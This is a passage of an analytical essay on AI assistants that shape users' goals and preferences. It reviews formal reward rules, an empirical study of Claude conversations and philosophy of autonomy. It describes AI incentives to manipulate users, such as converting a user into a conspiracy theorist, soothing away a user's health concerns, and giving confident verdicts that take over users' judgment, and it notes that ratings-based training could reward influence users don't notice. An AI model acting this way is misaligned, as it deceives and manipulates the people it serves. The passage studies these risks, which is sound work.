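Influencing Bob gives the AI a higher total reward from the third step on, so the AI would convert him if it planned at least three steps ahead and leave him alone otherwise. A stronger objection from Bob would not help much. Even if ordinary Bob rated the first exposure −1,000, influencing him would still give the AI a higher total by the thirteenth step, because he would object only once before the influence changed him.

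Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the AI can earn a higher average score per step from the changed self than it ever could from the original, then over a long enough period, making the change always earns more real-time reward.

Even if the numbers are right, the claim that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that a point from one Bob is worth a point from the other, and that adding up points over time measures how well a life goes. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating his objection. If ordinary Bob increased it in proportion to the number of steps, conspiracist Bob could increase his enthusiasm to match, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

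Most people would probably side with the AI in a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She rates a nudge −100 when she is tired and +100 when she is energized. When energized, she also wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't like it.

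Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the scores can get Diana to exercise without also turning Bob into a conspiracist. People judge the two cases differently because of facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the theories are true, whether exercise is good for Diana, and whether she gave permission. If she asked for the nudges when she was rested, that seems to favour the trainer. But conspiracist Bob would ask for his videos just as sincerely, so a request can't settle the matter unless we know how the person came to want what they are asking for.

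### Holding the AI to the original goal

A natural remedy is to have the AI serve only the person's original goals. It would score every step by *R*θ₀, where θ₀ is the person's self before the AI did anything. This works well for ordinary Bob. The AI never shows him a conspiracy theory, because it gets no reward for a later Bob's enthusiasm.

It works badly for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further step −10. An assistant that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there for as long as it can. It thereby causes him to stop wanting this life, although it aimed only to satisfy his original preferences.

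Derek did say that he would accept being unhappy, and some poets would agree with him. That gives the assistant a reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep him writing after years of misery. By then he knows what the life is like, which he didn't when he asked for it. Unlike P, who recovers from mania within months, Derek dislikes poetry for as long as the assistant keeps him writing it.

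Lock-in means holding a person to the goals they had at one moment, so that they can't outgrow them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, serving his original goals means feeding him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the AI would try to win him back. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

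Lock-in can also work by keeping people away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a human player and a robot put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. The player begins by caring only about deliveries, but doing a task makes her like it more. If her liking for onion work is θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, each onion she puts in a pot raises it to ½(1 + θ), so her first onion would raise it from 0 to ½. A robot that serves her original preferences therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when using them would improve her score. Alice's assistant might do something similar without refusing any request. It might never mention a dance class, because she could come to prefer dancing to the marathon she had asked it to prepare her for.

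### Eight rules for whose wishes count

The table lists all eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, applied to Alice's arrangement for October. The last two columns show whether an AI following the rule would convert Bob, who starts as his ordinary self, and whether it would push Derek into poetry.

| Rule | Instruction to Alice's assistant | How it fails | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek? |
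|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Please her each day by that day's standards | It pays to make her easier to please | Yes | No |
| Final reward | Make the Alice of 31 October approve of the whole month | It pays to shape the Alice who gives the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | Serve the Alice of 30 September throughout | Lock-in, and possibly misery | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Serve the goals she would have had each day without the assistant | It can't help her improve on those goals, and may still change her for the worse | No | Yes |
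| Constrained real-time reward | Please her each day, but leave her goals to develop as they would have anyway | There may be almost nothing it can do | No | No |
| Myopic reward | Please her now and ignore the future | It can't plan, and may change her anyway | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Serve one version of her, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
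| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Do only what every Alice she could become finds at least as good as doing nothing | There may be nothing it can do | No | No |

Only the constrained rule and unambiguous desirability leave both men alone, and both do so by having the AI do nothing. Because Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, the AI also does nothing for her, and she stays on the couch.

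Under final reward, the best plan is to push Derek toward poetry until the last step and then stop, which brings back the ambitious Derek, who looks over all the poetry and approves. An assistant that answers to Alice as she is on 31 October could similarly make sure she is cheerful that evening.

Two of these rules resemble how companies already train AI systems, though neither matches exactly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

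Making the AI look only one step ahead removes its reason to convert Bob, but not its reason to use influence that works immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it. YouTube tried planning over longer periods partly to avoid this. Longer planning can remove the incentive to mislead people but add an incentive to make them addicted, which takes time but brings a larger reward.

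Alice's written instructions amount to initial reward with an end date. The date limits how long they can lock her in, but it doesn't protect her from anything the assistant did before she wrote them.

### What would have happened anyway

Several of these rules depend on the inaction baseline, which is how the person's goals and life would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use it to define influence. Let π be the AI's policy and π₀ the policy of always doing nothing. Each policy gives a probability to every possible sequence of selves θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …. The AI influences the person's goals if these probabilities differ between π and π₀.

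Under this definition, an AI can influence someone without intending to. If an assistant reschedules Alice's evenings at random and she loses interest in her friends as a result, it has influenced her. Some other researchers count a change as influence only if the AI gains from making it, because they think accidental changes are usually more innocent. The broader definition seems better for Alice, because she loses interest in her friends whether or not the AI gains from it.

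By this definition, a person who asks an AI to hold her to a plan can't detect its influence on her goals just by checking whether they have changed. Suppose Alice puts a value of 10 on her health after a bad blood test, and without help this would drift down to 8 over a year as she forgot the fright. If the assistant keeps it at 10, it has influenced her goals even though they haven't changed. If the value falls to 8, the assistant may have had no influence.

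The baseline is hard to define. A news feed has to show its readers something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In their example about misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For Alice, inaction might mean that she never had an assistant, or that the one she has relied on for three years stops responding tonight, and she would turn out quite differently in each case.

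Nobody can observe the baseline either, because she lives through October only once. Someone has to estimate it, and the assistant might be the best forecaster of what she would have become without it. If it had changed her, it could say she would have changed anyway, and she would find it hard to show otherwise.

The baseline also isn't always worth protecting. Without the assistant, advertisers and food companies would have had more influence over Alice's dinners. A person whose goals are drifting toward addiction might want an AI because it would make her turn out differently.

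### When every possible self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability as a way to permit some influence without ruling on which kinds are legitimate. An AI's policy π passes if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Here *EU*θ(π) is the total score that self θ expects to give the policy over the whole period, including the times when the person is a different self. A self is reachable if something the AI could do could produce it. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one such that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

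Over three steps, conspiracist Bob rates constant exposure at 300 and inaction at −300. Ordinary Bob rates exposure at −300 and inaction at 30, and his objection alone is enough to rule exposure out. Showing Bob a single video would fail too, because ordinary Bob loses 110 points each time the AI shows him one instead of doing nothing. Inaction always passes, since no self can rate it below itself, and it is the only option that passes here.

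The same thing would quickly happen to Alice. She could become someone who lives for burgers, doesn't care about her arteries, and would rather have no assistant than one that refuses her orders. That possible Alice has a veto even if she never comes to exist. An AI's abilities help determine which people Alice could become, so a superior digital mind that could make her into many different people would face many more vetoes than a simple program. Taken literally, the rule would therefore let the most capable AI do the least to help her.

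The assistant would therefore be allowed to do more if its abilities were limited. If it can refuse orders but has no control over what Alice reads or whom she sees, it can produce fewer versions of her, so fewer of them have to agree. This is a reason to keep its powers narrow even if it is trusted.

One of the paper's less realistic examples suggests that the rule can also permit too much. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. His AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of himself he could become thinks drinking two is better than one, so the rule permits the influence. But his own score for his life falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries all the time and still misses his target.

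None of the Charlies can express a wish not to become anxious, because each compares the two policies by his own standards, and the anxious Charlie is anxious under both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a person's wishes about being changed. Those wishes matter most for authorized steering, since Alice might accept any number of refusals and reminders but not want the assistant to frighten her.

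### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that unambiguous desirability would probably lead to inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, and would rather limit it than try to prevent it. Their paper sketches a framework and contains no experiments.

The framework separates beliefs from preferences, which θ combines. If the assistant correctly tells Alice that her usual salad has more salt than a burger, she may change her order, but her goal stays the same. If the claim is false, her goal is still the same, but the assistant has deceived her. If the assistant makes her stop caring about salt, it has changed her goal. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but they let θ cover both because current methods of learning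 preferences can't reliably tell them apart. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs their own variable, though they admit that a system would have to infer both beliefs and preferences from behaviour.

They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to general values. They distinguish the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, which people control. For example, the assistant might choose which recipe to suggest to Alice, while its designers decide whether a button that lets it plan her dinners appears at eleven at night.

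The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being, as it estimates it, within five limits. It must not create too much conflict between her layers of preference. It must not leave her with too much regret when she looks back at the end. It may move her preferences only a limited distance from a baseline. It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

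Several of these limits would not have protected Alice in the case where her assistant soothed away her worries. She has stopped caring about the goal that opposed the burger, so her wants no longer conflict and she has no regrets when she looks back. The assistant could have done this without telling her anything false. The duty to keep her options open applies mainly when the assistant is unsure what she wants, and by the end it is quite sure. Her protection therefore depends mostly on the limit on influence.

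Kanwal and Tran define this limit by the distance *d* between the average preferences a person would have at time *t* under the AI's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

The distance must stay at or below a maximum δ at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget *B*. Suppose Alice would have kept valuing her health at 10, but the assistant lowers this to 9 and leaves it there. The distance is then 1 every month. After a year the total is 12, and it keeps rising even though nothing else has changed. Over enough time, any lasting change would exhaust a fixed budget, including a change she was glad of.

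The formula has other weaknesses. The maximum δ limits the size of the gap, not the speed of change as intended, so a sudden drop from 10 to 9 is as acceptable as a slow one. Averages can also hide large effects. An assistant that was equally likely to raise Alice's 10 to 15 or lower it to 5 would leave the average at 10 and count as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares all the probabilities, not just the average. These faults look repairable, and the paper presents the formulas as a starting point.

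A larger difficulty is that the framework leaves a lot open. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they don't say how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret or distance, how large δ and *B* should be, or which baseline to use. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for a teaching system, and they concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

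The value of *B* determines the answer in most cases. If *B* is zero, the rule is close to the constrained rule and the AI can do little, while a very large *B* would permit the soothing. Alice could choose *B* herself when she authorizes the steering, which seems better than leaving it to the company, but the assistant might have shaped that choice too.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

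It is hard to find out whether present AI systems change people's goals, but easier to look for related effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality or her value judgments, or lead her to act against her own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

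| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential for distortion | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none detected |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe potential means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or a user systematically left moral judgments to it. The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential. The rates are low, but 0.048% of 1.5 million is about 720 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential to distort beliefs, if the rate they found for such conversations held.

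The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness, where Alice's requests would fall, and below 1% of those about software development.

Neither positive figure in the last column measures goal shaping. The 0.048% concerns beliefs. Some of these users became convinced that relatives or the police were watching them, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. They may have wanted safety and honesty all along but acted on false beliefs. The 0.018% includes people who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They could tell something had gone wrong because their values had stayed the same.

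Distorting a user's value judgments comes closer to changing their goals. The researchers detected no case of this, but they found many conversations that risked it. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether to leave a partner, and Claude gave confident verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users themselves valued. Users rarely pushed back.

But the method could find a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. A user whose goals an AI had successfully changed would see nothing to complain about, so she would not be counted. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that such distortion doesn't occur. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change that took several months. About 60% of the conversations used a single model, Claude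 Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may differ for other companies' assistants and for newer models.

Some users had more or less authorized the AI to run their lives. They called it "Master" or a guru, asked permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Such deference was rare and isn't necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another's authority. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, those in which users treated the AI as an authority were more likely to contain signs that distortion had occurred. People in trouble may be more inclined to defer, so this doesn't establish that deferring caused the harm. Still, it is a reason not to treat a user's willingness to hand over control as a sign that doing so is safe for her.

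The same study includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of over 500,000 conversations, given between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users' actions or value judgments had been distorted. Users seem to have marked the AI down only for influence they noticed.

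An assistant trained to win such ratings could therefore learn to influence people in ways they don't notice, much as Carroll and colleagues' analysis of final reward would predict. The evidence for this is indirect. Users chose which conversations to rate, they rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the period, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to a change in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people rated.

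Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. This one's training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited an AI to take over the user's judgment, collected up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment, so selecting for predicted preference gave users almost no protection on these prompts. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, so the test can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

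## Telling a person's own change of mind from a produced one

When a user gives her assistant a thumbs up, she may be approving of something it has made her want. A student who thanks her teacher may be doing the same. Teachers try to interest pupils in subjects that used to bore them, friends talk each other out of bad plans, and people pay therapists to help them want different things. If shaping someone's goals were always wrong, all these helpers would be doing wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person's wishes change. Knowing what separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones matters more when the helper is more capable.

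Two hypothetical versions of Alice are both on a diet in September and off it by January. The first, convinced Alice, spends several Sunday afternoons discussing the diet with her AI assistant. They look at her blood tests, how much the diet is likely to lower her risk of heart disease, and the dinners with her sister that she has been missing. She argues back, checks some of the figures and decides that the diet isn't worth it.

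In the other version, soothed Alice and the assistant never discuss whether she should keep to the diet. Whenever she mentions her cholesterol, the assistant says something kind and moves on to a pleasanter subject, and by January she has stopped mentioning it. Both Alices eat the same burgers and say that life is too short to worry about lunch. They now want the same things, so we can't tell them apart by judging what they want. The difference has to lie in how they changed, or in how they would respond to something new.

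### What she endorses now

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a person's desires are her own depends on how they fit together. Niker, Felsen and colleagues explain in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence* that, on his view, a decision is autonomous if the desire behind it fits the person's higher-order attitude, meaning her attitude toward having or acting on that desire. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she didn't crave it is therefore not acting autonomously, but one who is happy with her craving is.

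Under this test, how she came to have the higher-order attitude does not matter. This is appealing because nobody chooses their parents or first language, and if outside causes disqualified a desire, people would have hardly any desires of their own. The test also lets the person herself judge whether a desire is her own.

Both Alices pass the test. Soothed Alice would have failed if her assistant had taken away her interest in salads but left her wanting to be someone who looks after her health, because she would then feel uneasy whenever she ordered a burger. But an assistant trained to satisfy her has a reason to remove that unease as well, and a sufficiently capable one could change the higher-order attitude along with the desire. Asking whether she approves of that attitude too wouldn't help, because such an assistant could also change her approval.

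The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a similar case about two professors. Ann works very hard because she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth prefers a more varied life until her dean gets brainwashers to secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to write and, when she thinks about it, wholly approves of her eagerness. She passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does, but her desire seems less her own than Ann's. Mele attributes this to the brainwashers having bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her values.

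### How the desire arose

John Christman, another philosopher, adds a condition about how a desire developed. Roughly, the desire is a person's own if she would accept that history when she thought about it, provided nothing was distorting her thinking. This separates Beth from Ann and still allows people's own desires to form through outside influence. A woman who learns that she loves books because her mother read to her every night will probably be pleased, but Beth would presumably be furious with the dean.

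Soothed Alice may not be able to find out how she changed. Her history consists of perhaps a hundred kind remarks, none of them memorable. A complete log would contain the remarks but not the reasons for them, and if she asked the assistant, it could truthfully reply that it had helped her stop tormenting herself. Christman requires only that she would accept her history if she knew it. Her ignorance may therefore not be a problem for his definition, but anyone applying it still has to find out what happened.

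Even full knowledge might not be enough. Soothed Alice could read the whole log, understand what the assistant did and feel touched. In September, she would have objected that this was endangering her health, but she no longer cares about that. Christman's condition about distorted thinking is meant to exclude such cases. But applying it here requires first deciding whether the soothing distorted her judgment, which the test was supposed to help settle.

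People can also dislike how they came to have a desire that is plainly theirs. A nurse might be embarrassed that she went into nursing to impress a boyfriend, and still be right to think of it as her vocation.

### Agreement before and after

If Alice had to agree in September as well as in January, the assistant could not get its permission just by changing her. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a test of this kind for governments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed judging a nudge by whether the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time, all the relevant evidence and freedom from bias. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later saw a difficulty with this, because some choices change the values people use when they look back.

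Pettigrew describes a man who would slightly rather stay childless. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but that gladness doesn't seem to justify it.

Hindsight can mislead people even when nobody has steered them. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child and would not exchange it for another. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

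Requiring Alice to agree both before and after the change would protect her from being soothed, because in September she would have refused. If she was instead convinced by figures, her change could pass, provided we imagine her September self seeing those figures. But the rule also excludes changes that depend on living through something. The reluctant father who becomes a devoted parent would not pass, because his earlier self would have refused however many facts he had.

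The rule can also permit too much. Pettigrew imagines another man, who values his possible lives as follows:

| When he judges | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

He prefers being a parent both before and after adopting, so he would agree to the nudge at either time. Yet he would value his life at only 12 if he adopted, while he would have gone on valuing it at 120 if he hadn't.

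Pettigrew's remedy is to have the person judge on behalf of all his selves, by taking a weighted average of their values. If this man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 he gets by staying childless, so the nudge fails. Pettigrew requires that the averages taken before and after a nudge both favour it. Unlike unambiguous desirability, which gives every possible self a veto, averaging lets one self's gains outweigh another's losses.

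Pettigrew supposes that the reluctant father values the childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8 beforehand, but values parenthood at 128 once he has the child. With the same weights, parenthood is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 before he adopts. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him after all, so the revised test can permit nudges toward growth that a person doesn't yet want.

Unfortunately, it allows soothing in the same way. Suppose that in September Alice values life on the diet at 12 and life with burgers at 8. The earlier half of the test favours soothing her if she would come to value life with burgers at more than 24, since ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 24 = 12. If she gave her future self only a tenth of the weight, the assistant would have to raise that value above 48. Enough enthusiasm can make up for any fixed weight above zero, and once she is that enthusiastic, her later judgment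 will favour soothing too. Pettigrew thinks people should normally give some weight to each of their selves, except those whose values they find morally abhorrent, and a love of burgers isn't abhorrent.

Alice could refuse to count selves that the AI had produced, but only if she knew which ones they were. This is a smaller problem for Pettigrew's governments, which can't keep adjusting a cafeteria menu until it makes one particular citizen very happy. Pettigrew also notes that many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. An assistant that asked Alice to decide might influence her answer.

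He suggests asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. This is useful whatever the weights are, because Alice might be happy to be off her diet and still object to the assistant having arranged it.

### Values she can't yet appreciate

Paul's work on transformative experience gives a reason to doubt the September verdict too. She argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not learn any other way and change what they care about. If so, a person who refuses beforehand doesn't know what she is refusing. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience to discover who they will become.

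Agnes Callard describes a more gradual kind of change, which she calls aspiration. Suppose Alice finds Bach dull but suspects, from the way her sister talks about him, that she is missing something. She can't yet listen to Bach for the same reasons as her sister, because she doesn't hear what her sister hears. Callard thinks it can be rational to act on an incomplete grasp of a value while trying to grasp it better. She calls the reasons for acting this way proleptic, or anticipatory.

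A guide could help Alice a great deal. A good music teacher might choose easier pieces first, make her sing before she sees the point, and encourage her through weeks of boredom. If she authorized an AI to do this, it might find the cantata that would first move her. Forbidding any influence toward values she doesn't already hold would deny her that help.

The way she comes to value Bach still differs from the way soothed Alice becomes indifferent. She is trying to acquire the value, she does much of the work herself, and each piece she comes to enjoy gives her a better basis for deciding whether to continue. She could also give up after the third concert. Soothed Alice was never trying to care less about her arteries, and she never learned anything about why caring less might be good.

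But it is easy to make someone suspect that they are missing something. Cult recruits often have this suspicion, and a superior digital mind could presumably give it to Alice about almost anything. Alice may also lose something if the guide succeeds too smoothly. Farbod Akhlaghi has argued that people have a right to discover through their own choices who they will become. An AI that already knew Alice would love Bach, and arranged her months accordingly, could leave her less to discover. Aspiration therefore gives much more support to a guide who leads her by stages toward something she has named in advance than to one who decides to surprise her.

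### What she would accept if she knew everything

The ideal conditions that Thaler and Sunstein describe suggest testing whether Alice would accept the change if she had all the facts and reasoned without error. This test doesn't depend on her views at any particular time. Its main advantage is that her actual ignorance, which the AI may have helped maintain, doesn't affect the result. Nobody has to ask her, either, so the test can't interfere with a nudge that works best unnoticed.

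But the answer may depend on whether Alice learns the facts before or after she is soothed. If she learned everything in September, including how the soothing would work, she would keep her diet. If she learned the same things in January, after the soothing, she might say that she understood the risk and no longer minded it.

Removing errors of reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because people disagree about what counts as an error. Pettigrew discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The extra £60 would do him more good in retirement, but he cares so little about his retired self that he prefers to spend it now. Some theorists would call this a bias and try to correct it, while others would respect it as his preference. Whether a nudge toward £200 is legitimate depends on who is right, and Alice's lack of interest in her arteries at seventy raises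 the same question.

David Enoch asks why it should matter what someone *would* have consented to, given that she didn't. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, sovereignty and non-alienation. Hypothetical consent can't provide sovereignty, which is having the final say, but it can matter for non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments.

This explains why a surgeon may reasonably consider what an unconscious patient would have wanted, since the patient can't have a say. Alice's assistant doesn't have that justification, because it talks to her every evening and could ask her. If it was right that she would have agreed to the soothing, the change might suit her, but she would still have had no say in it. She would probably also have only the assistant's word that she would have agreed.

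### Reasons she can weigh

Convinced Alice changed her mind because she heard reasons and weighed them, which is how teachers and friends, at their best, influence people. Niker and colleagues offer a model that helps describe the difference. In this model, a person accumulates evidence until the tally reaches a bound, and then she decides. Her existing values help determine how far away each bound is, and so how much evidence she needs.

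Suppose Alice would give up her diet once the evidence against it reached a bound of 10. Her Sunday discussions supplied 10 points of evidence. The soothing supplied almost none, but it lowered the bound until a bad day at work was enough to reach it. Niker and colleagues present the link between their philosophy and brain science as preliminary, and nobody could measure Alice's bound in practice.

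They also argue that autonomy requires the ability to revise one's values in response to evidence. They borrow the example of Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His son's unmarried household is stable and his grandchildren are flourishing, but Pat can't reconsider his belief. He endorses it, it fits his other values, and he acquired it honestly half a century ago. He would pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's, but he still seems to lack something that autonomy requires.

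Unlike the other tests, this one is fairly easy to try. Each Alice could get a letter from her doctor saying that her cholesterol has risen sharply. Convinced Alice should reopen the question, because she relied on figures that have changed. Soothed Alice may ignore the letter. That would be a warning sign, but not proof that anyone had steered her. Nobody manipulated Pat into being stubborn, and a person can take bad news seriously and still decide that she prefers burgers.

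Requiring reasons for every change would rule out some legitimate ones. A therapist may treat a fear of dogs by having the patient sit near one, and nobody learns to love Bach by argument alone. A weaker rule, that influence must not bypass reason, may permit some manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if bypassing reason means cutting out deliberation altogether, as in popular stories about hypnosis, then guilt trips and emotional blackmail don't bypass it. Soothed Alice's assistant could also say that it didn't bypass her reason, since she was free to think about her arteries at any time.

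A more capable AI could also satisfy the test by choosing which reasons to give. The encyclopedia raises this worry even about nutrition labels, which may draw people's attention to health rather than taste even when every figure is true. Suppose there are twenty good reasons for keeping the diet and twenty equally good ones for dropping it, and on those Sundays the assistant raised three for keeping it and twelve for dropping it. Alice checked all fifteen and weighed them correctly, but she would have kept her diet if the assistant had chosen differently. The Alice who was convinced might then be as much the assistant's product as the Alice who was soothed.

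Human teachers select their reasons too, but their pupils also hear from other people. Alice can get some of the same protection by asking somebody the assistant didn't choose to make the best case for the diet. If she then goes back to it, the assistant's selection of reasons probably explains her earlier change of mind. If she still prefers burgers, there is much better evidence that the decision is hers.

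### People who defend choices they didn't make

Most of these tests rely at some point on asking a person what she wants and why. Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on the answers. Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose. In the original 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other one, and asked for the reasons for the choice. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 students detected only 13% of the switches immediately and mentioned about 10% more later. Many explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

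Few people care much about a stranger's photograph, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come away and uncovered reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding the surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

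Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged from the transcripts that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their view at least once. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, and those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing them. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

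*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such effects last. On a tablet, 140 participants rated political statements from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, after the tablet had moved two of them to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out their position, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many answers were then on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original.

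| Type of answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Participants had been less confident about the answers they failed to correct, and weakly held opinions cross the midpoint more easily. The altered answers were chosen at random, so it is fairer to compare all of them, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. In that comparison, the false feedback shifted opinions by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week.

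When participants accepted a false answer, the shift a few minutes later was about 10 points larger if they had also explained the false position. This difference isn't clear when the corrected answers are included. But Strandberg and colleagues replicated the main findings with another 232 people. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more of the false answers, while political involvement made no difference.

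Other studies give reasons for caution. Strandberg and colleagues cite one about faces in which the change in preference had disappeared after a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't reported anything wrong, so some of them may have partly noticed the changes. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so some apparent blindness may be deference. That should not reassure Alice, because she has more reason to defer to a highly capable assistant than to an experimenter she doesn't know.

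*Depolarizing American voters*, a study of false feedback on political attitudes, proposes that people infer their reasons from what they take to be their own answers. If so, soothed Alice could explain fluently why she dropped her diet, and she might sound as thoughtful as convinced Alice. Asking her to explain might even strengthen the new attitude. It would be better to show her what she wrote in September before asking why she changed.

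Alice would also need a copy of her recorded goals that the assistant can't edit. Participants in these experiments were misled by a false record of their own views, and an assistant that kept the only record of Alice's goals could mislead her in the same way with a false "As you said in September". Applying the results to her is a conjecture, because the participants' answers were only minutes old and nobody was trying to change a goal they had held for years. The assistant could also soothe her without saying anything false. The experiments give good reason to treat later endorsement as weak evidence, but not to ignore it, since participants corrected about half of the false answers in two of the Swedish studies.

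### Checks that don't rely on the AI

Alice's present opinion of her new goal can safely serve as a veto, so if she dislikes the goal, the assistant shouldn't steer her toward it, however it came about. But even if she likes it, other people should be able to establish some facts about it without asking the assistant.

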